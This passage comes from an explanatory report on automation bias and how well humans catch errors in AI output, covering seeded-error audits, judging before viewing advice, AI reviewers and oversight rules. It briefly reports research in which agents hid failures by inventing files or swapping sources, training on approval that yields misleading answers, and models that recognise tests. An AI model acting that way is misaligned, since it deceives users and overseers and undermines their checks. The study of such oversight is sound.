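Other results suggest that people can improve. Participants caught nearly twice as many silent defects after they had seen their own mistakes, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and because the systems are changing faster than people can adjust. These arguments have some force, but Anthropic's figures show that users do change how they supervise. It is still unknown whether this change helps them catch more errors.

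The evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied suggests a simpler cause than declining ability. Its reviewers kept writing about as many comments as before but fell behind because the work multiplied. An organisation with worn-out reviewers needs training and breaks, while one with overloaded reviewers needs more reviewers or less output to review.

Evidence supports only half of the proposed feedback loop. The RLHF experiment shows that training on people's approval can produce answers that mislead them. It doesn't show that approval from tired or deskilled users makes the effect worse, because the researchers did not compare evaluators in different states. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential. They use it to answer the objection that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI to share people's goals. They argue that this training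 can't replace human checking if it relies on approval from people who no longer check. This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but it would not apply to training that used an independent measure of correctness.

### An alert system and a current agent compared

Most of the older evidence on automation bias concerns machines that give short answers, such as a label on a radar track or an alert on a satellite image. Current AI agents differ from those machines in several ways that affect the person checking them. The last column of the table gives an overall judgment of whether the evidence from analysts, pilots and missile crews makes the problem look larger or smaller than it is with agents.

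| | Alert system | Current agent | The older record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of output | One label or warning | Pages of text or code, or a long series of actions | Understates the problem |
| Independent evidence | Often arrives with the alert | The reviewer has to find or create it | Overstates it for work she can test, understates it for summaries |
| Pattern of errors | A few kinds, which operators can learn | Many kinds, which vary with the task and the wording of the request | Understates it |
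| Skill gap | A trained person can usually judge the case herself | The user may be unable to do the work | Understates it, least for experts |
| Passing review | The system gains nothing from approval | Training may favour errors that reviewers miss | Understates it, by an unknown amount |

AI output is often longer than an alert and takes more time to check. An imagery analyst can settle many alerts in seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each single-function program in which they found the silent defect, including time spent repairing it. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-written pull request had 66 changed lines, against 41 for the others. Breaking the work into small pieces doesn't solve the problem, since a permission request is about as short as an alert and Anthropic's testers still missed most of the dangerous ones. Short pieces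 also come in large numbers, and the danger may come from their combined effect.

**Independent evidence.** The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most and could not repeat the radar track. A programmer can run a program as often as she likes, with any input she chooses. In this respect, checking software is easier than the air defence case suggests, provided that the reviewer thinks of the right test. *Looks Fine to Me* found that participants did so about half the time. An analyst can compare each sentence of a written summary with its source, but Shin's results suggest that the worst mistake may be an omission. An alert system can also omit things, by failing to flag a launcher, but its user usually knows which images it searched and what it was looking for. A reader of a summary may not know what the system left out as irrelevant.

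An AI agent's mistakes are harder to learn to predict than those of the Patriot missile system. The share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, a difference the researchers had not foreseen when they piloted the tasks. Shin's models reported or omitted the same finding depending on how he phrased the request. An analyst who has seen a system summarise fifty trade reports correctly has therefore learned little about how it will handle a question about submarines, though she will probably feel that she has.

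A trained imagery analyst who doubts an alert can look at the picture and identify the object herself. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that he understood the output he expected but not all of the code that produced it, so he accepted the code and ran the tests. The beginners' catch rate of 17% shows how little such checking can catch. The older record is a better guide to experts checking work they could have done themselves than to people without that skill. It will become a worse guide for experts too if agents take on longer tasks. The MIT projection already suggests that ordinary people's review of a strong AI can add more errors than it removes.

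Language models are often rewarded in training for winning approval, whereas the detectors in the Patriot and satellite cases did not benefit when an operator accepted their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures from their users by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. The experimenters set up the obstacles in that research, so we can't infer from it how often agents do this in ordinary work.

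In the older evidence, the closest parallel to a model trained on a reviewer's verdicts is an enemy who hides a launcher from both the software and the analyst. But the enemy only occasionally learns whether the camouflage worked, while the model may get a verdict on thousands of answers.

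## Ways to keep reviewers checking, and the rules that require them

The right remedy for weak review depends on its cause. An analyst with too many drafts to check needs different help from one who defers to the machine. Almost every remedy takes time, and several make people reject more of the machine's correct outputs as well as more of its wrong ones.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

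An agency can make analysts record their own judgment before the software shows its answer, as the West Point cadets had to do. The analysts then have to look at the evidence, and they have their own answer to compare with the software's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the idea with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Yan randomly assigned 80 to decide before seeing an AI recommendation, 80 to see the recommendation first, and 80 to work without AI. For each of twelve short classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the set tasks, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

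When the advice was misleading, participants who had judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of choosing the right plan for the right reason. When the advice was right, they had 0.82 times the other group's odds. That difference could be due to chance, but the plausible range runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

Even a small loss on correct advice matters when the machine is nearly always right. Suppose people who see the advice first answer correctly 40% of the time when it is wrong and 70% of the time when it is right. Under Yan's odds ratios, people who judge before seeing the advice would score about 56% and 66%. Judging first then gains 16 points on wrong outputs and loses 4 on right ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, judging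 first is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong output does at least 27 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true for a missile warning, but it probably isn't for a summary of trade news.

Other trials have had mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong advice affected their judgments, particularly when it came first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", or interrupting people before they accept an answer automatically, for example by making them wait for it. This reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendation did, but it mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Explanations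 Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), cognitive forcing also made people follow correct predictions less often, so they did no better than people working without AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing procedures did not reduce bias.

How long an analyst needs to make her own judgment before seeing the AI's output depends on the task. Identifying a vehicle in a picture before the label appears takes a few seconds, but judging ten reports before reading the AI's summary takes the forty minutes that the summary was supposed to save. An agency could ask her to judge the reports first for one summary in twenty, which would add an average of two minutes per summary. That would catch few errors directly, but it would keep her in practice and regularly show her how well the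 AI performs.

### Making an answer easier to challenge

Software that explains its answers does not always help people spot the wrong ones, although developers often hope it will. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. A link to the exact sentence in an intercept meets that condition, but a fluent paragraph about why the AI believes that the submarines left port does not, because the analyst still has to read the intercepts. Explanations can also make wary people more willing to accept an AI's advice, as they did in the Israeli targeting experiments.

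McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, describes what an analyst would need from a tool to check it. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy, which an AI might summarise by writing that the suspect drove "evasively". McMahon wants the tool to list the facts first: the suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. It should then label its interpretation as such and cite a source for what evasive driving looks like. An analyst who sees the list may think of other explanations, such as a drunk driver. The tool should also revise its conclusion if a later report shows that someone else was driving.

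A doctoral dissertation on military cyber intelligence tested three ways of getting people to challenge an AI's output. Its 156 participants worked on tasks involving intercepted signals, imagery and public sources. Adversarial questioning, which confronts a conclusion with objections, worked better than generating alternative scenarios or using aids for reasoning about probability. It raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group and helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. That gain equals 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a study with about 39 people per group, so an agency should want to see it repeated. The gain is also in overall accuracy, so part of it may have come from cases in which the AI was right.

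### Planting known errors

Airports have used seeded errors for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener who spots it that it was a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. An EU regulation requires screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before going back to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

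Planted targets also counter the prevalence effect, because people search better for things they expect to find. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. One image in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images with a T and gave feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the original images without raising more false alarms. In a harder version with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter.

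When students had to look for both a T and an O, and every planted target was the same letter, the benefit did not extend to the other letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked sooner at shapes resembling the planted letter but did not examine more of each image. An analyst whose agency plants only wrong dates may therefore get better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing that three reports share one source.

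Becker and colleagues also list methods that failed to remove the effect in earlier research. Making people wait before answering did not help, nor did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. The effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target and could not answer "nothing there", but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item really was a target. An agency could still use the first step by asking analysts to name the weakest sentence in every AI summary. They would have to read the whole summary to choose one, though they might then approve it without further checking.

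Planting enough errors to change reviewers' expectations takes a lot of work. The extra images in the first experiment raised the share of images containing a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, an agency would have to plant 320 errors for every 1,000 real outputs. The agency would also have to remove each planted error afterward. At an airport, the planted image disappears from the screen, but a colleague could copy a false sentence from an intelligence draft into another report before it is removed.

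### Measuring the catch rate

Even a few planted errors can show whether anyone is checking. If an agency plants 100 and its analysts catch 60, the true catch rate lies between roughly 50% and 70%. That range is narrow enough to tell a working check from a nominal one, such as the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected, but too wide to show whether a new version of the software has lowered the rate from 60% to 55%. Nor can so few errors rank individuals, because an analyst who catches 6 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Testing fifty analysts with ten errors each would measure the whole office's rate to within about four points.

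Measuring the catch rate on natural errors is much harder. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, someone has to check 100,000 outputs to find about 100 errors. At one minute each, that takes nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person. If each check is a careful comparison of a summary with its sources, which takes forty minutes, the total is about 37 years of work.

The auditors also have to be better than the reviewers they are measuring. Suppose there are 100 real errors and the reviewers catch 60. If the auditors find only half of the other 40, the agency will count 80 errors and report a catch rate of 75% instead of 60%. Errors that neither group can see, such as a missed launcher that was well camouflaged, are left out of the calculation. Seeding avoids this problem because the agency knows how many errors it planted.

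But seeded errors may not resemble the ones that matter. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall detection rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the others. A screener might also learn to look for signs of a fake image rather than for weapons.

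The mix of planted errors matters as much as their realism. An analyst might catch 80% of wrong numbers but only 20% of missing facts. If 90% of the planted errors are wrong numbers, because those are easy to write, and the rest are missing facts, her measured detection rate will be 74%. If the software's real errors are split evenly between the two kinds, her real rate will be 50%. The agency could report a separate rate for each kind of error and plant mistakes that the same software has actually made, though these would include only mistakes that somebody had noticed.

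The measured detection rate also depends on how often an agency plants errors. A hundred planted errors among 100,000 outputs would hardly change what analysts expect to see, so the measured rate should be close to their normal one. A hundred among 1,000 would make errors common and might put analysts on alert. If the agency plants errors at that higher rate only during an audit, it will measure how well analysts check during audits rather than at other times.

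### Making reviewers answer for mistakes

A reviewer who bears more of the loss from an error has more reason to look for it. In the earlier example, checking is worthwhile for a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss only if the machine's error rate is above 12.5%. If she bears half of the loss, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

Paying participants for accuracy in one experiment raised the rate at which they overrode a faulty AI from 20.0% to 42.3%, according to Shimabukuro (2026). Even with incentives and feedback, their accuracy was 44 points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Shimabukuro's blog post is a second-hand account written with help from an AI model, so the figures need checking against the original. They fit the idea that low effort explains some of the deference but leaves much of it unexplained. Being watched may have a similarly limited effect. Becker and colleagues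 cite research in which recording people on video improved their searching overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect.

Accountability can also make people defer to the machine. Doctors who prescribe against NarxCare's recommendations risk their licences, so agreeing with it protects them. But if an agency punishes reviewers for every missed error and never for a wrong rejection, they can protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly odd. *Flow-by-Flow* cites the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system that she did not really control. It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to hold analysts responsible for things they can control, such as whether they opened the sources, and their managers responsible for giving them time to do so.

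### Checking fewer outputs

Reviewers may catch more errors by checking a tenth of the outputs thoroughly than by checking all of them badly. One version of this approach, letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident, did best in the MIT fact-checking experiment. An agency that selects cases this way should also check a random sample of those the AI decided, since it can be confident and wrong. Twenty random checks a day would come to 5,000 in a working year. If one output in 1,000 were wrong, thorough checks would find about five errors, which is too few to measure the error rate precisely but enough to show whether it had risen tenfold.

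*Flow-by-Flow* argues that institutions should limit how much material enters review. It models the load on reviewers as the number of outputs times the time each one needs, and shows that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes a workforce growing by a fixed number of people. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth can delay it much longer, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

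The proposal is for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how many people apply. It would score each submission on countable features, such as pages and references, cap the total load, and make submitters beyond the cap wait. In a simulation, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding and training reviewers. The simulation's parameters were assumed, so the three-year figure is only illustrative.

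An intelligence agency has an easier problem, because it decides how many drafts its own software writes. But speed and volume are often why it bought the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that, with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A commander who needs that many fewer people won't want to add many back as reviewers.

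### Training

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The West Point results seem to suggest the opposite. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that they suggest training to reduce the risk for military personnel "could be effective".

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a review can be right that training can't prevent a bias even if training halves it. The cadets still followed some wrong advice, so their education had not prevented the bias. It may have reduced the bias, though the comparison with civilians can't prove that.

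Experiments on warnings come closer to testing instructions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced how often they followed its mistakes in one experiment, and a general warning did so in another. In the third, the general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but they copied its mistakes less often when they later worked alone. A warning takes little effort to give, so it may be worth giving even if the benefit is unreliable. The benefit probably won't last through months of correct outputs, though none of these experiments tested such a period.

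Training that shows people their own misses seems more promising than telling them that machines err. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught silent defects nearly twice as often after seeing how their first programs had performed, though they also had more practice by then. Hawley's account of Patriot suggests that training should cover the software's typical errors, since crews had never learned which kinds of track it tended to misclassify. Such lessons go out of date whenever the developer changes the software. Skill at the underlying task lasts longer, and it accounted for much of the cadets' advantage.

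### AI checking AI

A second AI might read what people don't have time to. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models show something like automation bias when they depend on another program's findings. They asked eleven configurations of models from four Chinese companies to decide whether pieces of computer code contained a security flaw, and gave them notes from a tool that analyses code without running it. They falsified some of the notes. A *false assurance* claimed that a safety check existed when it did not, for example by citing a line of code that did something else. A *false alarm* claimed that a check was missing when it was there. The models could have refuted either by reading the code.

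False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. One model's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%. False alarms did no significant harm, and they raised the same model's accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%. They led it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found, whereas assurances gave it nothing to look for. False assurances also changed verdicts more than false alarms did across seven further models, although a few models resisted both.

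In intelligence work, "no launcher in this image" and "three sources confirm" are both assurances. If the pattern carries over, a second AI will check the detector's alerts well but catch little of what it missed. The study covers only short code samples, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, so stronger systems may do better.

The best remedy changed the procedure by having the model verify each note in a separate step before it judged the code. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on code the researchers had not used before. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to check raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but failed on a new set.

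*Flow-by-Flow* correctly objects that an AI reviewer makes mistakes too, so somebody has to check it. Checking the reviewer takes less work than checking every output, though. An agency can give an AI reviewer thousands of seeded errors in an afternoon, and the reviewer doesn't get bored or lose practice. Anthropic's classifier, tested with planted commands, did far better than the human testers. The measured detection rate will hold only for errors like the planted ones, and only until the developer or an opponent changes something. The most capable models may also recognise that they are being tested.

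### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in policing, border control and medicine. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

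The Act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore use a face-matching system without meeting any of these duties, while a police force using the same system would have to comply.

The Act also requires developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. It has no equivalent requirement to state how accurate reviewers are. A police force could know that its system is wrong in 2% of cases without knowing whether its officers catch most of those errors or none.

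Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis across the US intelligence agencies. It grew out of reforms that followed the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Its nine tradecraft standards include describing the quality of sources, separating information from assumptions and judgments, considering alternatives, and making accurate judgments. They apply to the analytic product, whether a person or an AI drafted it, and the false submarine sentence could score well on several of them. McMahon notes that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology. He wants a new version to make clear that the human analyst owns the analysis, and he wants AI training for everyone in the agencies.

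Two international texts on military AI address automation bias. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a voluntary commitment that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". According to Kahn and colleagues, the May 2025 provisional text from a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons goes slightly further and would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would presumably require measuring it, but the clause doesn't specify how, and the text covers weapons rather than intelligence analysis.

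| Rule | Applies to | Main safeguard against over-reliance | Requires a catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk civilian AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | Reviewers who know about the bias and can override the system | No |
| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Analysis by US intelligence agencies | General standards for sources, reasoning and accuracy | No |
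| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI in states that endorse it | Training | No |
| UN expert group's provisional text (May 2025) | Autonomous weapons, if states adopt it | Measures to detect, correct or mitigate the bias | Not explicitly |
| EU rules on airport screening | Baggage screeners | Retraining below a minimum score | Yes, for planted images |

The EU thus has a measured minimum standard for people who screen luggage for knives, but not for people who check AI in a hospital or at a border. One reason is that airports have a stored library of threats to plant as tests, while there is no agreed library of errors for thousands of different AI systems. Compliance with the UN text could at least be measured. The Declaration relies on training, which Parasuraman and Manzey thought could not prevent the bias.

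None of these rules covers a decision by commanders to accept errors. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues write that initial reports that operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were likely incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. If so, better-trained reviewers would have changed little unless the commanders also changed those levels.

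### Critics of mandatory oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He says people mostly can't perform the oversight these rules expect, and that the rules make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms because a human reviewer seems to deal with the problem. In his view, the reviewer also takes the blame that should fall on the officials who chose the system. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting it.

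In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people miss errors and add new ones, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving someone the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. They propose designing it better. They define oversight as a deliberate activity by named, trained people, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can also cover more than one output at a time. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of a brain scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance over many cases. If the radiologist became complacent, the senior colleague might notice the pattern.

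The reply shows that Green's evidence doesn't count against every form of oversight, because it is mostly about individuals reviewing individual outputs. But the framework is a plan, and Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate it as an open problem. Layers of oversight also help less than they appear to if each relies on the one below, as when the supervisor and the commander both trusted the analyst's reading of the submarine reports.

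Another reply is that a weak check may be acceptable if the AI makes fewer errors than people do. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that in high-stakes work the number of serious failures matters more than the rate, and wider use can raise that number. This is a good reason to limit the AI's use but a weaker reason to require a human signature, which would reduce failures only if the signer catches some of them.

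Green disagrees with Gaube's group about how much to expect from reviewers, but both positions imply that an agency should have evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Secret analysis is hard to review publicly, but a legislative committee or inspector general with the right clearances could see what share of planted errors the reviewers caught, and the errors themselves.
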